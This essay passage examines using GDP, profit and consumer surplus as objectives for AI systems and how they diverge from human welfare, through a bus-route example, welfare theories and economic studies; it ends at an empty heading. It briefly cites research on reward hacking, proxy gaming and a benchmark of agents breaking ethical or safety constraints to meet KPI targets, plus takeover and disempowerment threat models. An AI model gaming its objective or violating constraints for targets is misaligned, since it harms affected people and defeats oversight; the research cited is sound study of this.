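# Human Welfare and Economic Metrics as Objectives for AI Systems, and What Counts as Harm When No One Is Directly Injured

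## Welfare, economic measures and objectives: the basic ideas

People who build or deploy an AI system give it an objective, a quantity that the system works to increase. Economic figures make convenient objectives because firms and governments already collect them, such as a region's output, a company's profit, or the sum that customers would pay for a service. Human welfare, or well-being, is how well people's lives go for them, and it has no agreed unit. Economists, philosophers and researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, ask how far economic figures can stand in for welfare and what a capable system does when the two diverge. The resulting losses can be hard to find, because they may involve no accident or visible injury and the people who bear them may never complain.

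Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its transport budget and tells it to raise the city's total output. One bus route links an outlying estate to a market, a clinic and a park. Most of its passengers are pensioners or people without work, who ride free and buy little when they get off. The system closes the route and moves the buses and drivers to a line between the airport and the business district. Hotels and offices there fill up, and output rises. Nobody is physically injured. The former passengers do not complain to the council, some because they do not know whom to write to and others because they never expected the bus to last. The data that reach the system therefore show the gain in output but not what these passengers lost.

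### Three theories of welfare

Whether the passengers are worse off, and by how much, depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes a person's well-being as what is good for that person ultimately, rather than as a means to something else. On all the usual views, money is only a means to the things that improve a life. Health comes closer, though few people think it is all that matters. Welfare can also be negative. A life of terrible and permanent agony may be worse for the person living it than no life at all. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

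Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham weighed an experience by its duration and intensity. By that measure, an oyster's life of faint contentment, if long enough, would have more welfare than eighty good human years, which many people find hard to accept. J.S. Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, but critics have long questioned whether that view is still hedonism.

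Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They must actually get it, not just believe they have. Objective list theories hold that several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard case on which the theories disagree. The machine gives its user any experiences they like for the rest of their life, such as writing a great novel, and the user never knows that the experiences are unreal. If welfare is pleasure, plugging in is an excellent choice. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a user who wanted to write a novel does not get what they wanted, because there is no novel. An objective list that includes knowledge and friendship also counts against the machine, because its user is wrong about nearly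 everything and may have no real friends.

Many readers think the experience machine refutes hedonism. The encyclopedia's entry calls this quick dismissal unsound, because a hedonist can answer that our distaste for the machine is a common-sense intuition, and that having such intuitions may itself lead to more pleasure. Desire theories also face objections. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If welfare is simply the sum of satisfied desires, taking the drug seems to make a person better off. Some desire theories instead hold that the best life is the one a person would want if fully informed. But John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and these theories seem to imply that this is the best life for her. Critics call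 objective-list theories elitist, because something can be on the list and so count as good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

These theories can disagree about the bus route. Suppose a pensioner used to ride to the park to meet two friends and now stays at home watching television. If she enjoys her afternoons as much as before, a hedonist finds no loss. A desire theorist finds a loss if she still wants to go, but the case is harder if she has stopped wanting to. An objective list theorist finds a loss whether or not she minds, because her friendships have weakened. More often, she is lonelier, misses her friends and sees less of them, and all three theories imply that her life has got worse.

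Economists mostly work with a version of the desire theory, for practical reasons. They can observe people's choices, but not their pleasure and pain, which are even harder to compare between people. If a choice reveals what a person prefers, an economist can rank that person's options and use money to express how much they prefer one to another. The measures in common use are based on choices, but Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices also reflect impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that economists cannot separate these from what the person values by looking at a record of choices.

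### GDP, profit, willingness to pay and consumer surplus

An economic aggregate is one number that sums market quantities over many people. The best known is gross domestic product, or GDP. *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for €0.60 and the bakery sells the loaf to a customer for €2, GDP goes up by €2, not €2.60. Statisticians can reach the same total by adding the value that each producer contributes (€0.60 at the mill, if it bought no inputs, and €1.40 at the bakery), or by adding up spending: household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. BEA also estimates GDP for states and counties, so an AI system could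 realistically be given a local output figure like the one in the bus case. Many people read GDP as a sign of how well a population lives, but the statisticians who compile it routinely advise that it has limits in that role, as the UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability* acknowledges.

Profit is what a firm takes in minus what it spends. A Macmillan economics textbook defines willingness to pay as the maximum price at which a person would buy a good. It depends on how much the person wants the good and how much money they have. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price, summed over all buyers. In an example from CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a customer who would pay up to €3.25 for a loaf and gets it for €2 has a surplus of €1.25. Producer surplus on each sale is the price minus the cost of making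 that unit. Adding consumer and producer surplus over all sales gives total surplus, which economists often use as a measure of "welfare" in a market.

Maximising one of these quantities can require quite different actions from maximising another. CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers* gives the example of an imaginary carmaker with fixed costs of $80,000, plus $14,400 for each car it makes. The keenest buyer would pay close to $40,000, and each further buyer would pay $400 less than the one before. The table compares the price that maximises the firm's profit with the price that maximises total surplus. The surplus figures are areas calculated from the book's demand line.

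| Quantity maximised | Price | Cars sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | $27,200 | 32 | $329,600 | $204,800 | $614,400 |
| Total surplus | $14,400 | 64 | −$80,000 | $819,200 | $819,200 |

An AI system that sets prices for this firm would sell twice as many cars under one objective as under the other, with the same factory, customers and data. At the lower price the firm loses its fixed costs, which total surplus leaves out. Under either objective, someone who would pay at most $14,000 gets no car, and we cannot tell from the figure whether that person has little use for a car or little money.

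The same ambiguity matters in the bus example. Suppose a pensioner would pay at most €1 for her free ride, while a business traveller would pay up to €30 for an airport bus that costs €10. Her surplus is €1 and his is €20, so in a sum of surpluses twenty pensioners count as much as one traveller. CORE Econ cautions that rich and poor buyers may value the same surplus in money very differently, and a system that maximises the sum ignores this difference unless someone adjusts for it.

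### Objective, proxy, constraint and specification

A city that asks for output presumably wants it for the sake of something else. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general situation with a designer, an agent and an environment. A reward function r* represents the designer's preferences between outcomes. Because those preferences are complex and hard to state exactly, the agent optimises an approximation of r*, called r̂. This approximation is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the alignment problem as the distance between what designers really want and the proxy the system learns from. Its example is a self-driving car whose true objective is to drive safely and comfortably. A natural proxy is to imitate human drivers, but getting better at imitation can make the car less safe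 or less comfortable.

Proxies are hard to avoid. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) points out that designers cannot reward an agent for maximizing happiness itself, because nothing measures happiness directly. They have to pick measurable stand-ins, some of which are closer to the real goal than others. For a journey, trip duration in seconds represents the wish to save time, and peak acceleration represents the wish to avoid collisions.

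A proxy's past correlation with its target is weak evidence that it will make a good objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why in symbols. Let M be the measure and V the thing of value. Even if M and V correlate positively, Corr(M, V) > 0, the policy with the highest expected M need not be the policy with the highest expected V. Suppose that richer cities have generally had happier residents. That correlation reflects how people have run cities so far, and a system that searches for whatever raises output most may find actions that those cities never tried. A proxy can still work well, but how well depends on the measure, the actions open to the system and the setting.

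A measure that one person treats as the true objective can be only a proxy for what someone else cares about. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives a business example in which the true objective is the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) and the proxy is the click-through rate (the share who click). This is sensible for the shop, but both rates are proxies for the shopper's welfare. A system that served the shop's true objective perfectly could still leave shoppers with things they regret buying.

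A constraint is a condition that the system must meet however much the objective would gain from breaking it. The city might ask for more output while requiring that every resident can reach a clinic by bus within forty minutes. Within an objective, a large enough gain for travellers outweighs a loss to pensioners, but a constraint, if it holds, rules out that trade. The specification is the full set of choices that define the system's task, including the objective and the constraints. It also settles whose gains and losses count, over how long a period, against what baseline (the state of affairs with which an outcome is compared) and from which data. The city wrote only one sentence, about output, so defaults settled every other choice, such as this year's figures, last year's output as the baseline, and payment records as the data.

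### How an objective enters an AI system

One route is training, in which a program or a second model scores what the system does and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people choose between two answers, a model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions supply the reward. This objective comes from preferences, so it has the weaknesses that Edelman and colleagues find in preferences generally.

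Another route is a written instruction, such as a user's prompt or a long document of principles that a developer writes for its models. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt itself as an imperfect proxy for the user's intent. The prompt omits requirements the user never stated, limits that seemed too obvious to mention and alternatives the user had already rejected. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still violate the intent. The city's instruction was incomplete in this way, since no official thought to add that the poor should keep their bus.

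Organisations also give AI systems performance targets, often key performance indicators (KPIs) like those managers set for staff. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) builds test scenarios around such targets, each in two versions. The "mandated" version directly demands the KPI result, while the "incentivized" version only puts the agent under pressure to perform well on the KPI. Comparing the two helps to distinguish an agent that breaks an ethical, legal or safety constraint under a direct demand from one that does so on its own.

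A single system can have habits from training, a prompt from its operator and a KPI from the operator's management all at once. Edelman and colleagues trace what happens to a user's wish for meaningful connection as it passes through such layers. The recommender system, the software that picks what appears in a feed, represents the wish as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each layer may serve the one above it faithfully while the figures no longer reflect what the user wanted. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the point to the whole economy and argue that AI developed within an economic system whose goal is growth is unlikely to be aligned with human well-being.

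### Three questions in order

The bus case leaves three questions. The first is whether the measure tracks welfare. If output rose only when people's lives went better on the whole, a system that raised it would at least be adding to total welfare, and the remaining dispute would be about who gets how much. How closely GDP and surplus track welfare, and whether they still do when a system is trying hard to raise them, is partly an empirical question.

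When the economic measure and welfare diverge, we need to decide which of the resulting losses count as harms. The passengers were not physically injured and had no contract with the bus company. On one common view, the closure harmed them if they would have been better off without it, but competing definitions give different answers.

The last issue is which losses the specification lets the system detect. Even if the closure was a harm, the system could respond to it only if the loss appeared in its objective, its constraints or its data. A complaint was one of the few ways the loss might have appeared there, and no one complained. If the forty-minute rule had been a constraint, the same system with the same objective would have had to keep the bus or find the passengers another way to the clinic.

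## What GDP and surplus count, and what they leave out

Economists have doubted that output tracks welfare since about the time they began measuring output. Simon Kuznets, who led the first official estimates of US national income, warned in a 1934 report to the Senate that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from a measure of its national income. In 2009 a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called on statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), the work of an expert group that included Stiglitz, quotes both statements.

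The calculation of GDP leaves out different parts of welfare at different steps. Statisticians could include some of them if they had more data, but GDP excludes others by definition.

### How welfare drops out of GDP

Statisticians decide what counts as production, and they mostly count what people sell. If a woman looks after her elderly father at home, her work adds nothing to GDP. If she takes an office job and hires a carer, GDP goes up by her salary and the carer's wages, although only the office work is new. Her father may be no better looked after than before.

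GDP also mostly leaves out free digital services, because their users pay nothing. The United Nations group expects this gap to persist. A 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts addresses part of it, but countries will need years to apply the revision, and headline GDP will still leave out much of the value.

The next step is to value each good at its price. A price can be a poor guide to how much a good does for people, as Adam Smith observed when he compared water, which is useful and cheap, with diamonds. The Hoover Institution's *Beyond GDP* starts from this paradox. In a survey for the institution, people said how much they would want to be paid to give up various things for a year, and the amounts were at least ten times what they spent on those things. People can name a high figure in such a survey without consequence, so the multiple may be too large.

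Statisticians then add up all final spending, whatever the reason for it. After a flood, what households spend on rebuilding counts as output, and nobody subtracts the destroyed houses. Similarly, in the bus case, a former passenger who now takes a taxi to the clinic can add her fare to the city's output. This makes the closure look better, even though she is spending the money to undo part of the damage it caused.

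GDP is also gross, which means it does not deduct what production uses up. A country that fells a forest counts the timber as output and does not subtract the forest. The United Nations group would track several kinds of capital, including natural capital, so a gain in machines and buildings could not hide a loss of soil or water.

A total does not show who gets what, since a million euros for one person and a thousand euros for each of a thousand people add up to the same amount. GDP covers a single year's output, so it does not measure how long people live or how much free time they have. A pensioner's death can even raise GDP per head, because it reduces the population and hardly changes output. In Northern America, GDP per head grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but the United Nations report shows that healthy life expectancy levelled off in the early 2010s and started to decline before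 the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Surplus and the compensation test

Total surplus includes some of what GDP leaves out. Users of a free map app spend nothing on it, so their entire willingness to pay for it counts as consumer surplus. But adding up surpluses gives each euro equal weight no matter who gets it, and that choice needs a justification.

The usual reason is a test based on 1939 work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, and the test let economists recommend some policies without comparing one person's welfare with another's.

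Take two people with incomes of €100,000 and €10,000 a year. A change gives the first person €2,000 and takes €1,000 from the second. Total income rises by €1,000, and the change passes the test, because the richer person could hand over €1,000 and keep the other €1,000. Now suppose that each person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so that a 1% raise does as much for one as for the other. The change in the sum is

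ln(102,000 / 100,000) + ln(9,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0198 − 0.1054 ≈ −0.086

So the total rises while the sum of log incomes falls. The richer person would have to gain about €11,100, instead of €2,000, to offset the poorer person's loss. If the richer person paid the poorer person the €1,000, their incomes would be €101,000 and €10,000, and the sum of logs would be about 0.010 higher than before the change. On this measure, the change is an improvement only if the richer person pays compensation, which the test does not require.

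The sum of logs is one simple social welfare function (a rule for ranking outcomes by the welfare of everyone in them), and a reader who rejects it can still reach the same conclusion from a much weaker assumption. The logarithm makes a euro matter ten times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one, but the gain is only twice the loss in euros, so any ratio above about two is enough for the change to lower total welfare.

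Defenders of the test have two good replies. The first is that a government can pursue the largest total and then share it out through taxes and benefits, though this works only if the government does redistribute. The second is that if a society adopts many changes that pass the test, the person who loses from one may gain from the next, so that most people eventually come out ahead. This requires the losses to fall on different people each time, and we have reason to doubt that they would if an AI system were maximising surplus. People with little money have a low willingness to pay for nearly everything, so the system would tend to impose losses on the same people, such as by closing the library used by pensioners who had already lost their bus.

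### How closely GDP follows a broader measure

All this shows that GDP and welfare can diverge, but not how far they do in practice. The best evidence that GDP is a fair proxy comes from Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, a working paper whose revised version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2016. The two economists imagine a person who will live out a whole life in some country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or dead at thirty. That person's expected lifetime utility is

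U = E Σ βᵃ u(Cₐ, ℓₐ) S(a)

where the sum runs over ages a from 1 to 100, C is consumption, ℓ is leisure (including time for work at home), S(a) is the chance of surviving to age a, and β discounts later years slightly. The utility of a single year is u = ū + log C + v(ℓ), where ū is a constant that sets how much a year of life is worth and v is the value of leisure.

They then look for a factor λ for each country i such that

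U_US(λᵢ) = Uᵢ(1)

In words, λᵢ is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States exactly as good as a random life in country i. If λ for some country is 0.5, then living there is as good as living in the US on half the consumption. In a simplified case, with no discounting or growth, the result splits into four parts:

log λᵢ = [(eᵢ − e_US) / e_US] · (ū + log cᵢ + v(ℓᵢ) − σᵢ²/2) + (log cᵢ − log c_US) + (v(ℓᵢ) − v(ℓ_US)) − (σᵢ² − σ_US²)/2

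Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption and σ² is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. The first part multiplies the difference in life expectancy by the value of a year of life in country i. The other parts are the differences in consumption, leisure and inequality.

Jones and Klenow first applied the full version to household surveys from 13 countries. The table gives some of their results, with GDP per head and welfare as percentages of the US level. The survey years vary by country, from 1993 to 2007.

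| Country | GDP per head | Welfare (λ) | Life expectancy | Hours worked per person | Spread of log consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 100 | 100 | 77.4 | 877 | 0.538 |
| France | 67.2 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 535 | 0.422 |
| Russia | 37.0 | 20.7 | 67.1 | 753 | 0.489 |
| South Africa | 16.0 | 7.4 | 60.9 | 650 | 0.864 |
| China | 10.1 | 6.3 | 71.7 | 888 | 0.508 |
| Malawi | 1.3 | 0.9 | 50.4 | 934 | 0.533 |

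France's GDP per person is a third lower than that of the United States, but its welfare is only 8% lower, because its people live longer, work less and share consumption more equally. South Africa's welfare is less than half what its GDP per person suggests, mainly because of early death and inequality.

Even so, the correlation between log welfare and log GDP per head was 0.98. In a rougher calculation for 152 countries, it was 0.96. A country's GDP per head is therefore a good predictor of its rank on this broader measure.

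The same data gave a median gap of about 35% between welfare and GDP per head. Both figures can be right because the richest country in the sample had more than 64 times the income of the poorest, so a gap of a third barely weakens the correlation across countries. The options open to a city's transport system might change local output by 1% or less, and we can learn very little from that correlation about whether a 1% rise in one city makes its residents better off.

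Growth rates come somewhat closer to that case because they compare a country with itself. Across nine countries, welfare growth and income growth had a correlation of 0.97. But Russia's rapid recovery after 1998 is an outlier, and for the typical country the two rates still differed by about one percentage point a year. Most of that difference came from longer lives, so GDP growth usually understated the improvement in welfare. In the United States, however, longer working hours and rising inequality reduced welfare growth by about 0.4 points a year between 1984 and 2006.

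Some of the agreement also comes from how Jones and Klenow built their measure. Consumption is a large part of GDP and the main ingredient of λ, so GDP and λ are almost certain to move together when incomes differ so much. The measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. *Air quality in welfare accounting*, which builds on their work, finds that leaving out the environment can make a country's relative welfare look much higher or lower than it is. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* notes that the results depend on a model, though they held up under the other assumptions Jones and Klenow tried.

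One of those alternatives greatly changes the result for Malawi, the poorest country. In the main calculation, Americans are 106 times as well off as Malawians. That figure values the years of life that Malawians lose at what a year is worth in Malawi, which the model puts very low. If we value those years as Americans would value their own, the ratio rises to 796. The correlation with GDP would be high under either choice, but anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths in Malawi would need to know which one the measure used.

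Estimates of welfare growth also depend on whether they count the number of people or only average welfare. In a follow-up with Jones and Klenow, Adhami and Bils gave weight to both the number of people alive and how well each of them lives. By this measure, welfare growth since 1960 averaged more than 6% a year, against 2% for consumption. Mexico and South Africa rose sharply in the growth rankings, while China, Germany and Japan dropped. Measures like these already inform spending decisions. The funder Coefficient Giving uses a similar approach to value policies that affect growth, and its *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) offers a simplified calculator that projects their effects over 300 years.

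### Income and happiness

Jones and Klenow assumed that utility rises with the log of consumption. Researchers can also study the link between consumption and utility by asking people how they feel, and economists and psychologists have argued about the answers for fifty years.

Richard Easterlin started the dispute in 1974, when he found that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones at any one time, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen between 1946 and 1970, even though incomes had. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so when everyone gets richer, nobody becomes better off relative to anyone else. If this fully explains the finding, a system that raises everybody's income equally does almost nothing for happiness.

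Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the finding in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction rose with the log of income at about the same rate between countries as within them. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that over periods of ten years or more, countries whose economies grew faster did not become happier faster. The long-run data are hard to interpret, partly because people may change what they mean by "very happy" as their expectations rise.

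A second dispute concerned individuals. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans. Respondents' ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with log income, but their reports of how they had felt the day before improved only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau when he used a phone app to ask working Americans how they felt at random moments of the day.

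Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and published the result in 2023. When they reanalysed Killingsworth's data, they found the plateau only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth. Their unhappiness eased as income rose to about $100,000 and then stayed much the same. For most other people, happiness kept rising with log income, and among the happiest it rose even faster above $100,000. The 2010 survey missed this because its questions were good at detecting misery but not at distinguishing degrees of happiness.

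The 2023 result supports using income as a proxy, since more money goes with more happiness for most people at nearly every income level. It gives less support to using total income. If happiness rises with the log of income, an extra €1,000 raises happiness about ten times as much for someone on €10,000 as for someone on €100,000. The same assumption turned the gain into a loss in the two-income example. The evidence also comes mostly from comparing richer and poorer people, who differ in health, work and much else, so it does not show what would happen to a particular person who got a raise.

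### When users would pay to be rid of a product

Economists measure surplus, unlike income, directly from people's choices, and they often argue that people who choose a product must be better off for having it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students.

The researchers first asked each student how much money they would want to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The researchers might later make a randomly chosen offer, and a student who had asked for more than that amount would not receive it, so students had no reason to exaggerate. This is the standard way to measure consumer surplus for a free service.

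The researchers then described a large-scale deactivation that would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. In one version, students said how much they would need to be paid to quit when all the other participants had also been asked to quit for money. In the other, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, for everyone taking part to go offline together. The table shows the average answers from platform users.

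| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student quits alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student quits and researchers ask the others to quit too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants quit, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the standard measure, TikTok and Instagram were each worth around $50 a month to their users. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, off the platform. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of TikTok nonusers and 56% of Instagram nonusers would have paid for the same thing.

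The two results fit together once we ask what each one compares. Write uᵢ(1, X) for person i's utility from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and uᵢ(0, X) for their utility from staying off it. With p as the price, which is zero here, a user's ordinary surplus is

uᵢ(1, X) − p − uᵢ(0, X)

and the surplus from the platform's existence is

uᵢ(1, X) − p − uᵢ(0, 0)

Ordinary surplus measures how much better off a person is using the platform than being the only one not using it, while the second formula measures how much better off they are than if nobody used it. Economists usually assume that not using a product has zero utility, which makes the two measures equal. But if being off the platform gets worse as more people join, ordinary surplus overstates the platform's benefit.

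Suppose a student would be €5 worse off using a platform that her whole year uses than if the platform didn't exist, and €30 worse off if she were the only one not using it. She joins, and her ordinary surplus is the difference, €25. If the platform then adds a feature that makes staying away more painful, so that she would be €50 worse off as the only non-user, her surplus rises to €45, even though she is still €5 worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues note that firms have an incentive to add such features, and give the example of the green bubbles in which iPhones display messages from Android phones. An AI system whose objective was ordinary surplus would have the same incentive.

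The sample limits how far we can generalise. The participants were students, and a larger share of them were women than among the platforms' users overall. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that the large deactivation would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt that it would happen probably did not create the result.

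Students did not want to get rid of map apps, and the surplus from the existence of those apps stayed large and positive. If students simply disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones, they should have wanted to get rid of map apps too.

It is less clear how many users feel trapped. Asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a month's shutdown. Among Instagram users, more preferred a world without the platform (57%) than would pay for a shutdown (46%). But the gap between the two kinds of surplus was large and statistically significant for both platforms, and it is this gap that undermines ordinary surplus as a measure of welfare.

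### Reading welfare from the price of risk

The errors described so far mostly make economic figures too high, but the figures can also be too low, especially when people gain access to goods that did not exist before. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s. No amount of extra income could have saved him from the infection that killed him in 1836, though about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure it today.

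Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes a stranger example from the same paper. Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year in food and 1% a year in string quartets. As food gets cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If nobody had invented the string quartet, GDP would grow at 5% forever, so the invention permanently lowers the growth rate even though it gives people more to enjoy.

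Trammell and Jones propose to infer welfare from what people will pay to avoid dying. If workers want $1,000 more a year to take a job that kills one extra worker in 10,000, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It depends on how much people value the rest of their lives compared with an extra dollar, so we can write

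VSL = (utility of remaining life) / (utility of one extra dollar)

A VSL can therefore rise because life has become better or because a dollar has come to matter less. To separate the two, Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, uses interest rates. If people save at an interest rate r, and their impatience is δ, then a dollar must be losing value to them at a rate of about r − δ a year. It follows that

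growth in the utility of life = growth in VSL + δ − r

One way to estimate growth in the utility of life is to divide the growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the growth of money invested in short-term government debt. This avoids having to define real consumption or adjust for new products such as smartphones. By Trammell's figures, the American VSL rose about 131-fold between 1940 and 2024, to $13.7 million, without adjusting for inflation, while money in short-term government debt grew 19.65-fold. If people value present and future utility equally, the utility of life rose 6.7-fold. A conventional calculation from consumption gives a less than twofold rise in the utility of a year of life.

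The published estimate is a more than fivefold rise since 1940, compared with about a doubling by the usual method. If that is roughly right, GDP has badly understated how much life has improved. But small changes in the assumptions change the estimate greatly. If impatience is set at 2% a year, Trammell's figure rises from 6.7 to more than 36. Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on government debt.

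The VSL could also have risen for reasons unrelated to how good life is. Trammell suggests that people may have become more afraid of death because fewer believe in heaven, or may have changed their minds about how dangerous jobs like coal mining are. The method gives serious reason to doubt that GDP growth captures the benefits of new technology, but it would be a poor objective for an AI system, because whoever chose the interest rate could determine whether the past eighty years counted as a success. It also does little for the pensioners on the bus route. Poor people accept less money for the same risk because they need the money more, so a system that compared people by their VSL would place less value on their lives.

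### Thirty-one indicators or one number

The United Nations group instead proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in its May 2026 report. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen cover current well-being, including healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction and time spent on unpaid care. Six cover inequality and exclusion, and the last six cover the capital that a society passes on. Nearly half of the 31 come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so most countries can start with data they already collect.

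One of the indicators is the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. In principle, it could reflect the loneliness of a pensioner who no longer sees her friends, which GDP never would. But a national survey would be unlikely to detect a change on one housing estate, so a city that wanted to detect the loss would have to survey the passengers itself.

A dashboard also gives no way to decide what to do when one indicator improves and another gets worse. If healthy life expectancy and loneliness both rise, the 31 figures do not show whether people are better off overall. The group considered two single-number indices to go with the dashboard, but its members could not agree on either. One adjusts household income up or down according to inequality, and the other also lowers it when health, the environment or other conditions fall short of a benchmark.

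The group mostly had difficulty deciding how much weight to give each measure in the dashboard. The UN's older Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, health and education, which is easy to explain but, in the group's view, essentially arbitrary. Experts or the public could set the weights, but the result would depend on who was asked and how. Researchers could estimate them from people's preferences, but for many parts of life nobody has done so. Anyone who wants an AI system to maximise welfare as measured by the dashboard faces the same problem, because the system needs a way to rank outcomes.

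GDP avoids this argument, which is a large part of the case for it. Its weights are market prices, so no committee has to decide how many haircuts are worth one operation, and a government that dislikes the latest figure cannot easily claim that someone chose the weights to make it look bad. Statisticians in different countries follow common rules, and a second team with the same records can check the first team's work. The United Nations group acknowledges that GDP's narrow focus is a strength as well as a weakness, because a single figure is easy to communicate and to compare across countries and years. GDP also comes out every quarter, while several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late. People the group consulted warned that if the alternative was too complicated, GDP would remain the default.

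According to the United Nations report, growth has also helped governments pay for health systems and schools, and has contributed indirectly to longer lives and fewer infant deaths. Together with Jones and Klenow's results, this makes a strong case for GDP as a rough guide to living standards across countries and over decades.

The case is much weaker for an AI system choosing between two bus routes. Market prices are also weights, and they give the most weight to the people with the most money to spend. The figure for the rise in the city's output could be correct and still leave out a pensioner's afternoon in the park, because the accounts were never meant to include it.

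## Whether output still follows welfare when AI does the work

Jones and Klenow found that GDP per head and welfare rise together across countries, but their data came from economies in which people did nearly all the work. Firms that wanted to produce more had to hire workers. The workers spent their wages, so firms made money by selling things ordinary people wanted. Governments taxed the wages and needed citizens to run offices and serve in armies, which gave even unfriendly rulers a reason to keep people healthy and educated.

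Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people largely because they needed people to run. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI systems come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, firms can raise output without paying those wages, which also weakens the other ways economies and governments depend on people.

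### Wages, ownership and prices

In an economy that produces 100 a year, workers might receive 60 and the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, 40. If AI then doubles output to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, total wages fall from 60 to 40 and income from capital rises from 40 to 160. GDP has doubled, but the average worker earns a third less if the number of workers stays the same.

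Total wages are labour's share times output, so when output doubles, the share has to stay above 30% for wages to rise. If output grew tenfold, a share of just over 6% would be enough. Workers may also own capital or receive money from the government, and the table shows how much difference this makes.

| What workers have besides wages | Income before | Income after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | 40 |
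| A tenth of all capital | 64 | 56 |
| A sixth of all capital | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Half of all capital | 80 | 120 |
| No capital, but the proceeds of a new 25% tax on capital income | 60 | 80 |

A 12.5% tax would make up the workers' whole loss and leave the owners with 140, three and a half times what they had before. The change therefore passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, even if nobody pays the tax.

Without such a policy, most countries would be nearer the top of the table than the middle. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is spread across the population because nobody can accumulate brains. Capital tends to be owned mostly by a small group, and AI services by an even smaller one. The paper predicts that labour's share of income will fall steeply as AI gets more capable and cheaper to run. Whether many people also lose their jobs depends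 partly on progress in robotics and on how low a wage people will accept.

Falling prices could help workers too, but the benefit is easy to count twice. If the 200 is adjusted for inflation, it already includes the average fall in prices. Workers gain more than the table shows only if the things they buy get cheaper relative to everything else. A relative fall of a third would make 40 buy what 60 used to. AI might well make tutoring or legal advice cheaper in this way, but rent is harder to bring down. Suppose a household spends half its money on rent. If rent goes up by half and everything else halves in price, its total bill stays the same.

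### What wages have done so far

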